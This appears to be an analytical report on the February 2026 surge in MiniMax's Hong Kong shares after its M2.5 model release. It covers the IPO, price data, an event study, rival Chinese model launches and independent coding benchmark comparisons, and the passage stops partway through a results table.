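# The February 2026 surge in MiniMax's Hong Kong shares after the M2.5 release

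## MiniMax, its stock market listing and the trading day of 16 February 2026

Shares of MiniMax Group Inc., a Shanghai company that develops artificial intelligence models, rose by as much as 30% on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on Monday 16 February 2026 and closed 25% higher. MiniMax had released a new language model, M2.5, a few days before. Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK as optimism over Chinese AI* (2026) linked the rise to investors' growing confidence in the technology of Chinese AI start-ups. Kwok's *BUZZ-China's MiniMax surges to record after M2.5 AI model release*, published by Reuters, reported a price of HK$854.5 during the session, up 25.7%. That was the highest price since trading began on 9 January and more than five times the initial public offering price of HK$165. The percentage gain implies that the shares had closed at about HK$680 the previous Friday.

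The trading session lasted only half a day because Hong Kong's exchange closes early on the eve of the Lunar New Year. It then stayed shut from 17 to 19 February, according to HKEX's *Holiday Notice* (2026). Mainland Chinese exchanges were closed all week, and American markets had a public holiday that Monday. Husna (2026), in *Hong Kong Stocks Trade Higher Ahead of Lunar Break*, described trading in the city as sluggish. The Hang Seng Index, which tracks Hong Kong's largest listed companies, gained only 0.52% and the Hang Seng Tech Index 0.13%, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong stocks wrap up Year of Snake on upbeat note* (2026). Zhipu, a rival AI developer whose formal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, was up 11% at one point but closed 4.7% higher.

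### The company and what it sells

Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax and was 36 when it listed, is its chief executive and chief technology officer. He had been a vice president at the research institute of SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, according to Zhang (2026) in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. The chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, also came from SenseTime, according to MiniMax's *Management Team*. Zhang dates the founding to December 2021, while Yicai's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* gives 2022. The company had its first text model by April 2022.

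Zhang lists the e-commerce group Alibaba as holding 13.7% of MiniMax's shares, the game developer miHoYo 6.4% and the internet company Tencent 2.6%, and also names Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund as an investor. Alibaba and Tencent also compete with MiniMax, since they train their own language models. The founders, Yan and Yun, hold a special class of shares that carry ten votes each on most matters, compared with one for an ordinary share, so they have far more voting power than their stake alone would give them.

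MiniMax builds models for text, video, speech and music. Most users reach them through its consumer apps. The biggest, Talkie (Xingye in China), lets users chat with virtual characters and averaged about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. Hailuo AI, which generates video from a written description, averaged 5.6 million. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over Hailuo videos showing their film characters. MiniMax denies infringement.

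MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a cumulative total of more than 236 million users by the end of 2025. In its listing document, the company explains that it counts registered accounts and activated devices, so one person can appear several times. The cumulative total stood at 212 million in September 2025, but fewer than 28 million users were active in an average month during the first nine months of that year.

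Businesses and programmers reach the models through a separate service, the Open Platform. A customer's software sends text to a MiniMax model over the internet and gets text back. MiniMax charges by the token, the industry's standard billing unit, which is often a word or part of one. A model working as an agent, which might read through a company's code, change it, run tests and try again, can use far more tokens than an ordinary chatbot question. M2.5 is a model for coding and agent work, so any money it earned would come largely through the Open Platform and MiniMax's own agent app. At the time of the listing, though, consumer apps still brought in most of the revenue, and the company was losing money.

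MiniMax was also small for its field. It described itself to investors as the world's tenth-largest developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), with 0.3% of the market.

MiniMax published M2.5's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. This matters to shareholders because anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model without paying MiniMax for each token. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* records that the weights are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The index found no published list of the training data, so "open weights" describes M2.5 better than Reuters's label, "open-source". NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* dates the upload to 12 February, a day before the release date Reuters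 gave, and shows that the American chip maker was offering the model on its own website two weeks later. Publishing weights can quickly win a developer a wide audience, but it also lets other companies compete with the developer in selling access to its model.

### How the shares came to market

Before it listed, MiniMax raised money privately, negotiating a price with a small group of investors in each round. In the last round, in August 2025, investors paid US$15.14 a share, which valued the company at about US$4.2 billion. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company instead sells shares to institutions and the general public at a single price. The shares then trade on an exchange, where their price changes from trade to trade.

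To list in Hong Kong, a company must normally pass one of several tests of profit, revenue or cash flow. MiniMax passed none of them and listed under Chapter 18C, a part of the exchange's rules for "specialist technology" companies. The stock's short name in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* is MINIMAX-WP, where W marks unequal voting rights and P is a warning that the company is at a "pre-commercial" stage.

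MiniMax opened its share offer on 31 December 2025, proposing to sell 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each. A price range lets the banks running a sale gather orders and gauge demand before they fix the price. Bloomberg Law's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that by 5 January the company had told investors it would charge HK$165, the top of the range, and planned to stop taking institutional orders a day early.

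MiniMax initially set aside only 5% of the shares for the Hong Kong public, who could apply until noon on 6 January for as few as 20 shares, at a cost of HK$3,333. Zhang reports that the public applied for 1,837 times the number of shares set aside for them, and institutions for 37 times theirs. The retail demand triggered a clawback, Zhang adds, a rule that moves shares from the institutions' portion to the public's.

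The subscription multiple of 1,837 is less extraordinary than it looks, because the public's initial portion was only 1.27 million shares, worth about HK$209 million. Much of the demand was also borrowed. Jiemian's *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* put margin loans, the money brokers lend to clients to buy shares, at more than HK$253 billion. Dividing that by HK$209 million gives almost exactly 1,209, so the loans alone appear to account for the multiple in Jiemian's headline. Investors who expect to receive a small fraction of their order also have good reason to order far more than they want. The orders show that the public was eager to buy at HK$165, but not that it had hundreds of billions of Hong Kong dollars ready to spend at a higher price.

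MiniMax responded by using an "offer size adjustment option" to add 3.8 million shares, or 15%, before trading began. This raised the total to 29.2 million shares, less than a tenth of the company, and the proceeds to HK$4.8 billion, or US$619 million, according to Caproasia. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) attributes the larger sum to the over-allotment option instead, but the size adjustment alone accounts for the share count.

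MiniMax's offer included an over-allotment option, which could add up to 4.4 million shares after the listing. Under such an option, banks sell more shares than the basic offer contains. They then buy shares back in the market if the price falls, which supports it, or take new shares from the company if the price rises. MiniMax's banks could support the price in this way only until 5 February, more than a week before the 16th, so official stabilisation did not cause that morning's rise.

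Trading began on Friday 9 January. The shares opened at HK$235.40, 43% above the IPO price, and closed at HK$345, 109% above it, according to RTHK. Zhang gives the close as HK$335, but this report uses HK$345 because RTHK and Caproasia agree on it.

### What a price in the market measures

Reports of these gains usually include the company's market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) gave a value of HK$71.9 billion, or US$9.2 billion, at the opening price on 9 January, which implies about 305 million shares. By that day's close, the value was about US$13.5 billion. The same number of shares at HK$854.5 each gives roughly HK$260 billion, or US$33 billion, for 16 February.

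MiniMax's market value of HK$260 billion is based on the price of the latest trades, applied to every share. Those trades involve a small part of the company, and some of the other shares could not yet be sold. When few shares are on offer, a modest amount of buying can therefore add a lot to market value. Between Friday's close and the price that Reuters recorded on Monday, MiniMax's market value grew by more than HK$50 billion, over ten times the amount the company had raised in its IPO five weeks earlier.

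The shares were also among the first that the public could buy in a leading Chinese AI start-up. At the start of 2025 these start-ups, which the press calls "tigers", were all private. The Wire China's *MiniMax's Moment* (2025) counted seven of them, each worth more than US$1 billion, and reported that many smaller firms cut back their ambitions that year as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put more money into their own models. Stock market investors who wanted a stake in Chinese language models had to buy shares in a company like Alibaba or Tencent, where a good model matters little next to income from shopping or games. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known American developers, were private too. On 8 January 2026 Zhipu became the first tiger to list, and MiniMax followed a day later.

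In February, investors could bet fairly directly on language models through two Chinese companies, each of which had been trading for little more than five weeks. Investors had no long record of published results on which to base a price, and hardly any comparable stocks. Both stocks had already risen at least 300% since listing, by Bloomberg's count. M2.5 gave traders specific news to act on, but MiniMax's price had already been climbing steeply, perhaps for other reasons as well, before anyone outside the company could have tried the model.

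The shares later fell below their IPO price. On 7 December 2026 they stood at HK$175.2 after rising more than 12% that day (伊万, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*), which implies a previous close of about HK$156. The fall does not by itself prove that buyers in February were wrong given what they knew then, but it raises the question of what drove the 25% rise. Buyers may have been responding to a model better than they had expected, the expectation that the business would soon earn much more from it, general enthusiasm for Chinese AI, or the scarcity of similar shares, and the share of the rise due to each is an open question.

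## What the trading data show, from the listing to late February

MiniMax closed at HK$680 on Friday 13 February 2026 and at HK$847 on Monday 16 February, a gain of 24.6%. The Friday price comes from *MINIMAX-WP* (2026), a quote page for the stock from the German trading firm Baader Trading. The Monday price is calculated from figures for the next trading day, 20 February. Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* gives a price of HK$970 for that day, and Interactive Brokers reported a gain of 14.52%. Dividing HK$970 by 1.1452 gives HK$847. The resulting gain is consistent with the rounded 25% in Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026). Bloomberg also reported a peak gain of 30%, which implies a price of about HK$884.

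The same arithmetic gives other missing closing prices. At 1.30 p.m. on 12 February etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial data service, quoted the stock at HK$618, up 20.5%, so it must have closed near HK$513 the day before. Lv and Zhang's price of HK$886.50 on the morning of 24 February, up 5.5%, implies a close of about HK$840 on the 23rd. On the morning of 12 January, the second day of trading, etnet's *Super Quote* (2026) had MiniMax up HK$127.60 at HK$472.60, which confirms the first day's close of HK$345.

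| Date | MiniMax close (HK$) | MiniMax | Zhipu | Hang Seng Tech Index | Hang Seng Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 345 | +109% from the offer price | – | – | – |
| 4 February | 532 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 February | 486 | −8.6% | – | – | – |
| 11 February | about 513 | no gain | – | – | – |
| 12 February | 588 | +14.6% | over +40% at one point | – | −0.9% |
| 13 February | 680 | +15.6% | about +20% | – | −1.7% |
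| 16 February | 847 | +24.6% | +4.7% | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| 20 February | 970 | +14.5% | +42.7% | −2.9% | −1.1% |
| 23 February | about 840 | −13.4% | −22.8% | – | – |

The share price swung widely between the listing and the launch of M2.5. By 5 February the stock had traded as low as HK$220 and as high as HK$599.50, according to Google Finance's *MiniMax Group Inc*. Kwok noted that the gain on 16 February was on course to be the biggest since 27 January, which implies that the shares had also risen by at least a quarter on 27 January, more than two weeks before M2.5. Most of the gain before M2.5 had come by the second morning of trading, and the close on 11 February was only about 9% above the price that morning.

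Investors traded HK$1.86 billion of MiniMax shares on Friday 13 February, according to Baader Trading, which was less than 1% of the company's market value. In the half-day session on Monday the 16th, turnover had reached HK$549 million when the stock was up 9%, according to Stock News' *MINIMAX-WP Shares Surge Over 9% to Record High*, and HK$973 million when it was up 13.5%, according to Deep News' *MINIMAX-WP Shares Surge Over 14% to Record High*. The larger figure dates from before 11 a.m., because at 10.59 etnet quoted a price above the highest in the Deep News report, so the session's total was higher. Although the wider market was quiet that morning, HK$973 million in at most an hour and a half is about twice Friday's average hourly pace for MiniMax, though trading is often busiest just after the open.

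### How much of the rise since listing came on 16 February

Adding up daily percentage changes gives the wrong total, because each is a percentage of a different price. The 24.6% gain on 16 February added HK$167 to each share, while the first day of trading, when the price more than doubled, added HK$180. Log returns avoid this problem because the log returns of successive periods add up to the log return of the whole period. A log return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old.

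| Period | Price (HK$) | Log return | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price to first close, 9 January | 165 to 345 | 0.738 | 45% |
| First close to 13 February | 345 to 680 | 0.679 | 41% |
| 16 February | 680 to 847 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Offer price to 16 February | 165 to 847 | 1.636 | 100% (after rounding) |

The day that made the headlines therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the rise since the offering. A fairer test of M2.5 measures from its launch. The price rose 65% from the close on 11 February to the close on 16 February, from about HK$513 to HK$847. That is 31% of the whole rise from HK$165, in log terms. The other 69% came earlier and needs some other explanation.

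The size of the rise also depends on the starting price. The shares were up about 413% from the offer price, but only investors who received shares in the offering could have earned that. They were up about 145% from the first day's close. Press reports mostly used the offer price, so their figures include the first-day jump and can be mistaken for a measure of the company's later progress.

### When MiniMax released M2.5

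Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS up 40%, MINIMAX-WP up 25%, the chip sector also soared!* (2026) reported on the afternoon of Thursday 12 February that MiniMax had launched M2.5 that day. Deep News and Stock News give the same date. Kwok, writing for Reuters, dated the release of the "open-source model" to Friday 13 February.

These dates may describe two different steps. MiniMax could have opened the model to its own customers on Thursday and published the weights some hours later. NVIDIA dates the upload of the weights to 12 February, but an upload late that day in American or universal time would have appeared in Hong Kong on the 13th. This sequence would reconcile all the reports, but it is an inference, and the exact hour of the upload is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the launch happened by Thursday afternoon, while the market was open. Kwok's count of three straight gains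 to 16 February means that the stock had not risen on the 11th.

Monday was four days after the launch but only the third trading session, counting Thursday. If the price was responding to M2.5, it had already responded in the first two sessions. MiniMax gained 14.6% on Thursday, after being up more than 21% during the day, and another 15.6% on Friday. Those two days accounted for slightly more than half of the three-day rise.

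### The event study and its limits

An event study estimates how far a share's return on the day of some news departs from what the market's own move would lead one to expect. The difference is the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)**

Here R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is a market index's return. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the index rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the index does not move. Researchers normally estimate both from a long run of trading days before the event, often more than a hundred.

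MiniMax had only 24 such days before 12 February, too few for a reliable estimate. The usual fallback is to set alpha at zero and beta at 1, which amounts to subtracting the index's return from the share's. For 16 February, with the Hang Seng Tech Index as the market:

**24.56% − 0.13% = 24.43 percentage points**

The choice of beta has little effect on the abnormal return because the index barely moved. Even with a beta of 3, the abnormal return would still be 24.2 points. Alpha matters more, since MiniMax gained an average of about 1.7% a day between its first close and 11 February, and treating that as its normal return would cut the abnormal return to roughly 22.7 points. But that rate is not a sensible estimate of a normal return, because a share that kept rising at that pace would double about every eight weeks.

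A large abnormal return means less in a share that swings widely every day. Baader Trading gives MiniMax's 30-day volatility as 131%. If that is an annual rate, as is standard, the typical daily move is about 8.3%. The log return of 22% on Monday 16 February was 2.7 times as large. Researchers commonly treat anything beyond about twice the typical move as unlikely to be chance. Monday's return exceeds that threshold, but Thursday's and Friday's, at about 1.7 times the typical move each, do not. The combined return over the three days exceeds it by more, at 3.5 times the typical move for a period of that length. However, the volatility figure comes from about five weeks of data that include two of the days being tested, and the jump on 27 January suggests that moves of this size were less rare in MiniMax than the calculation assumes.

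MiniMax's gains on the first two days look stronger against the broader market, which fell on both. The Hang Seng Index lost 0.9% on Thursday (Husna, 2026, *Hang Seng Retreats After Recent Strength*) and a further 1.7% on Friday (Husna, 2026, *Hang Seng Under Pressure, Ends Week Little Changed*). Measured against that index, MiniMax's abnormal returns over the three sessions were about 15.5, 17.4 and 24.0 percentage points, a total of 57.

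These data rule out the explanation that MiniMax simply rose with the market, but they don't show what caused the rest of its rise. Attributing an abnormal return to one piece of news requires assuming that no other relevant news reached investors in the same window. At least one other relevant item did on 16 February, when Stock News reported that the broker Guotai Haitong had begun covering MiniMax with a favourable rating, although its target price of HK$620 was below Friday's close.

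Other AI shares also rose that morning. Deep News' *Hong Kong Stocks Stage V-Shape Recovery with Tech Sector Leading Gains* (2026) lists Haizhi Technology Group up nearly 30%, Maiyue Technology up more than 10% and Vobile Group up more than 8%. Haizhi gained more than MiniMax. The Hang Seng Tech Index gives such small companies little or no weight, so comparing MiniMax with the index does not filter out enthusiasm for small AI stocks. Using Zhipu as the benchmark instead reduces MiniMax's abnormal return on the 16th from 24.4 points to 19.8. On the 13th, the first full session after the launch, MiniMax's abnormal return against Zhipu is negative because Zhipu rose more.

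A closing price also can't show why investors traded. An investor who had tested M2.5 and raised their forecast of MiniMax's sales would push the price up in the same way as one who bought because the shares had risen on Thursday and Friday.

### Why the largest gain came in the third session

If investors had understood M2.5 at once and priced it correctly, the gain should have come on Thursday, with later moves as likely to be down as up. The gain may have been delayed because programmers needed time to try the model, and the weekend gave them two days to publish what they found. Friday was also a poor day to buy, with every sector of the Hong Kong market falling. If so, Monday's buyers had better information than Thursday's.

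Monday's trading fits that account only loosely. News from the weekend would have been available at the opening, but more than a third of the day's rise came in the last hour or so of a session that ended around noon. The stock was up 15.1% at 10.59 and closed up 24.6%. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which had been down more than 1.9% at its low, also recovered during the session. Better sentiment toward technology shares may have helped, or buyers may have been following the price.

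*Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, by Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev (2001), examines a well-known case of a share price jumping on old news. EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company, had rights to some experimental cancer drugs. On a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about the research behind them. EntreMed's shares had closed at about US$12 on Friday. They opened at US$85 on Monday and closed near US$52, and other biotechnology shares rose too. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the essential findings more than five months earlier. Huberman and Regev concluded that public attention had raised the price without any genuinely new information.

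Like EntreMed, MiniMax made its largest gain after the main news was public, in a market where related shares were also rising. But the two cases differ considerably. The market had had months to absorb the science before the *Times* article appeared, whereas M2.5 was four days old and people were still finding out what it could do. MiniMax's shares had also risen sharply on the day of the launch. EntreMed shows that attention alone can move a small company's shares a long way, so attention could explain MiniMax's gain on 16 February, but the comparison doesn't establish that it did.

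EntreMed's shares closed above US$30, more than double their old price, in each of the three weeks after the article appeared, although the article contained no new information. MiniMax's close of about HK$840 on 23 February, almost the same as its close on the 16th, is therefore not enough to show that the market had reassessed the company and confirmed the higher value.

### Zhipu's larger rise and the other launches

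Zhipu had released GLM-5, its new flagship model, on Wednesday 11 February, a day before M2.5. Wallstreetcn reported that it had 744 billion parameters, or weights, up from 355 billion in the previous version, and used about 40 billion of them at a time. Zhipu had trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens of data, up from 23 trillion, and said that programming performance had improved by an average of more than 20% in its own tests. It also confirmed that GLM-5 was "Pony Alpha", an unidentified model that had already topped the popularity chart at OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many developers.

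On 12 February Zhipu also raised the price of its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by about 30%. Chinese developers had spent much of the previous period undercutting one another, and raising prices while demand is growing gives investors some evidence about future revenue. MiniMax, by contrast, was presenting M2.5 mainly as cheap to run for its quality, according to a *South China Morning Post* report that Kwok cited. Low running costs may attract customers, but they don't show how much each customer will pay.

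Zhipu's shares reached HK$492 on Friday 13 February, up around 120% on the week, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). MiniMax rose around 40% that week, while the Hang Seng Tech Index barely changed. Bloomberg added that Zhipu had hired advisers for a second listing, in Shanghai, which may also have encouraged buyers. Bloomberg's prices suggest that even after MiniMax jumped 25% on Monday, Zhipu was still ahead, up about 127% since the close on 6 February against roughly 75% for MiniMax.

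A less flattering explanation for MiniMax's 24.6% rise on Monday, 16 February, is that its shares were catching up with Zhipu's. Zhipu had more than doubled in a week, and investors who thought they had missed that gain could turn to the only other newly listed Chinese company of the same kind. Zhipu's rise of just 4.7% that Monday fits this explanation. The next session, on 20 February, fits it much less well, because Zhipu gained 42.7% and MiniMax 14.5%, widening the gap between them again.

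More launches came in the same days because developers wanted to reach users before the Lunar New Year holiday. In an 11 February note quoted by Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan called the launches the most intense wave of flagship releases in the history of the Chinese internet and AI industry. ByteDance introduced the video generator Seedance 2.0, an image model and Doubao 2.0. Alibaba was preparing Qwen 3.5 and a 3 billion yuan campaign to attract users. On 16 February, Deep News reported a new request on Hugging Face to add support for Qwen 3.5 to a widely used software library, which observers took as a sign that the model's release was close.

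Investors were also waiting for a new model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose release a year earlier had set off worldwide excitement about the country's AI. DeepSeek had reportedly planned to release the model, V4, in mid-February, and by the 11th it had updated its existing service to handle documents of up to a million tokens. A strong V4 would have competed seriously with M2.5, but Bloomberg counted the expected release among the reasons for buying Chinese AI shares. That makes sense if investors were betting on the whole group rather than on one winner.

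Shares in AI chip designers, which stood to benefit whichever model did best, also rose on 12 February. Iluvatar CoreX was up 25% in the afternoon and Biren nearly 10%. Wallstreetcn attributed the chip rally to rising demand for computing power. M2.5 may have raised expectations of that demand, but so may GLM-5 and the models from ByteDance and Alibaba. Because so many models came out within one week, no choice of event window isolates the effect of M2.5.

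MiniMax's shares continued to rise and fall with Zhipu's after the holiday. The Hang Seng Tech Index lost 2.9% on 20 February, according to Stock News' *Hong Kong Stocks Close Lower on First Trading Day of Lunar Year*, and Interactive Brokers listed falls of 4.9% for Alibaba and 6.3% for Baidu, which also develop AI models. MiniMax and Zhipu both rose strongly that day, in very light trading with mainland exchanges still closed. Investors were treating the two young companies differently from the established technology groups.

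On Saturday 21 February, Zhipu appealed to chip suppliers for help because it lacked the computing power to serve GLM-5's users. It admitted that it had rolled the model out too slowly and handled existing subscribers badly. Its shares fell 22.8% on Monday. MiniMax fell 13.4%, although its rival's shortage might have been expected to help it. Some holders may have been taking profits after the rise on the 20th. The two stocks moved in the same direction in each of the four sessions from 13 to 23 February.

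On 24 February Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and training their own models on them, which it called "distillation attacks". It counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges across the three companies. By 11.05 that morning in Hong Kong, MiniMax's shares were up 5.5%, while shares in Zhipu, which Anthropic had not accused, were up 15.9%.

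## Tests of the M2.5 model

On the day MiniMax's shares rose 25%, Bloomberg quoted Ke Yan, head of research at DZT Research in Singapore, who said that M2.5 performed "very close" to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on several benchmarks, including one for software engineering. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If Ke was right, MiniMax was selling a model nearly as good at coding as the best available, for a small fraction of the price, and a large rise in the shares would be easier to justify.

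### Design, training and price

M2.5 has about 230 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them to process each token. It is the same size as M2, the first model in the series, for which MiniMax's technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures of 229.9 billion and 9.8 billion.

This design is called a mixture of experts. Each layer of the model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them to process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the saving in computation with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two experts out of eight. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters. All 47 billion must still be held in memory because the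 next token may need different experts. M2.5 uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, a much smaller share than Mixtral.

MiniMax trained M2.5 heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In its launch announcement, *MiniMax M2.5: Built for Real-World Productivity*, the company said it had used more than 200,000 realistic coding environments in over ten programming languages and had turned most of its employees' tasks into training environments. A single score at the end of a long task doesn't show much about which steps helped, so MiniMax also scored the intermediate work, and it rewarded the model for finishing quickly. It also said M2.5 already completed 30% of the tasks in its daily operations and wrote 80% of its new code, but it didn't explain how it had measured either figure.

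MiniMax offered two versions with the same abilities. M2.5-Lightning generated 100 tokens a second and cost US$0.30 per million input tokens and US$2.40 per million output tokens. The standard version ran at half that speed and, according to the announcement, cost half as much, which would be US$0.15 and US$1.20. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, later listed the standard version at US$0.30 and US$1.20, so MiniMax may have halved only the output price. Anthropic charged US$5 and US$25 for Opus 4.6.

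### What one coding task cost

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models doing the same work. An agent also sends most of the same text back to the model at every step. Developers usually charge much less for repeated text that they have cached, meaning already processed and stored. SWE-rebench (2026), an independent coding benchmark, found that caching cut the average cost of running an earlier Claude model from US$5.29 a problem to US$0.91.

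SWE-rebench's tests on problems from February 2026 allow a direct comparison. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two, on the assumption that every token is charged at the full input price.

| | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used per problem | 2.33 million | 1.30 million |
| Input price per million tokens | US$0.30 | US$5.00 |
| Cost per problem without caching | US$0.70 | US$6.48 |
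| Reported cost per problem | US$0.13 | US$1.12 |

M2.5's input price was about one-seventeenth of Opus 4.6's, but M2.5 needed 79% more tokens, and a finished attempt cost roughly one-ninth as much. This is close to MiniMax's claim that a task on M2.5 cost 10% as much as on Opus 4.6.

Other testers found different savings. OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, put the difference at about 13 times. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported US$0.46 a task for M2.5 and US$1.22 for Opus 4.6, or 2.7 times as much. Caching may explain the smaller gap. Vals AI's cost for the previous model, M2.1, works out at about US$0.31 per million tokens, close to the full input price, which suggests that its runs of MiniMax models received little or no discount for repeated text. Customers with the same problem would have lost much of the price advantage.

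MiniMax also advertised that M2.5 could run continuously for an hour for US$1. At 100 tokens a second, an hour's output costs US$0.86, which leaves US$0.14 for input, enough for fewer than half a million tokens at the full input price. By MiniMax's figures, a coding task used 3.52 million tokens in 22.8 minutes. The advertised rate therefore fits work that consists mostly of output, and an agent processing a large codebase could cost more, even with caching.

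### How SWE-bench Verified sets and grades a task

Most of the comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. Each task is based on a real fault or request reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share and maintain code, and later resolved by programmers. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it must change the code. It can read files and run commands to do so.

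The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which shows that nothing else has broken. The model has no access to either set. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

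OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unclear or had unfair tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. These are still a narrow sample of programming. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that all 500 come from 12 Python projects, and 231 from one of them, the web framework Django. Vals AI classifies 455 of the tasks as taking an hour or less.

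A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A harness with better tools or instructions can raise the same model's score.

### The scores MiniMax published

MiniMax reported that M2.5 solved 80.2% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four runs. MiniMax ran the test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and replaced the standard instructions. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6. The difference of 0.6 percentage points equals three tasks out of 500. For a score near 80%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 1.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), so this difference does not establish which model is better.

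MiniMax also ran both models in two other harnesses. M2.5 led 79.7% to 78.9% in Droid and 76.1% to 75.9% in OpenCode. Ke's description therefore fairly summarized the published SWE-bench scores.

M2.5 was near parity with Opus 4.6 mainly in coding and agent work, where MiniMax had concentrated. In MiniMax's own results, published on the Hugging Face model card, M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 86.3 to 95.6 on a mathematics competition, 85.2 to 90.0 on graduate-level science questions and 44.4 to 52.0 on scientific programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 19.4, below both Opus 4.6 (30.7) and its own predecessor, M2.1 (22.2). It led Opus 4.6 by 70.0 to 53.0 on a test of following precise instructions.

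Several of the other results in the announcement, including those for office work, financial modelling and expert web search, came from internal tests that MiniMax had designed. The company claimed only that M2.5 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous flagship, at building complete applications.

### Independent tests on the same tasks

SWE-bench's maintainers tested the current models themselves in February, using the same simple harness and instructions for each. Willison reported on 19 February that M2.5 solved 75.8% and Opus 4.6 solved 75.6%. Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. These results are the strongest independent support for Ke's remark, because MiniMax had no control over the run. They also suggest that about four points of M2.5's 80.2% depended on the harness and settings MiniMax had chosen.

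Vals AI also used a harness called mini-SWE-agent and found a larger gap, with M2.5 at 74.2% and Opus 4.6 at 78.2%. Opus 4.6 was ahead on tasks of every length up to four hours. The older M2.1 scored 74.8% in Vals AI's testing, slightly more than M2.5. The difference is too small to show that M2.5 was worse, but Vals AI found no improvement on the benchmark that MiniMax put first in its announcement.

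OpenHands tested M2.5 on a wider range of work, including building new applications, designing web pages, writing tests and gathering information. In *MiniMax M2.5: Open Weights Models Catch Up to Claude Sonnet* (2026), it ranked the model fourth, behind only models in the Opus family and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex. M2.5 was the first open-weights model to beat Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line, in OpenHands' recent tests. In hands-on use, M2.5 finished every task, sometimes after further prompting, but it once sent code to the wrong branch of a project and occasionally failed to mark its answer as instructed. OpenHands had early access from MiniMax and, under an arrangement with the company, was offering the model free to its users for a limited time. Even so, it concluded only that M2.5 matched Sonnet, a lower standard than Opus.

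In *MiniMax 2.5 vs. GLM-5 across 3 Coding Tasks*, the coding firm Kilo compared M2.5 with Zhipu's GLM-5 on three programming exercises. GLM-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 and M2.5 scored 88.5, but M2.5 finished in 21 minutes, while GLM-5 took 44. Three exercises are too few to rank the models.

### Independent tests on new tasks

A model may have seen a public benchmark's problems and answers during training. To avoid this, SWE-rebench collects new problems from GitHub each month. It tests most models in the same setup, with five attempts at each problem.

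M2.5 did much worse against Opus 4.6 on these tasks. On 48 problems from January, M2.5 solved 39.6% and Opus 4.6 solved 51.7%, according to AI-RADAR. On 57 problems from February, the figures were 54.6% and 65.3%, which put M2.5 23rd among the 34 systems with results. Between the two rounds, SWE-rebench dropped its limit of 80 steps per attempt and made other changes, so M2.5's higher second score is not evidence that the model had improved.

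| Coding test | Who ran it | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | M2.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, launch scores | MiniMax for M2.5 | 80.2% | 80.8% | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified in Droid | MiniMax | 79.7% | 78.9% | +0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified in OpenCode | MiniMax | 76.1% | 75.9% | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, February run | SWE-bench | 75.8% | 75.6% | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Vals AI | 74.2% | 78.2% | −4.0 |
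| New tasks, January | SWE-rebench | 39.6% | 51.7% | −12.1 |
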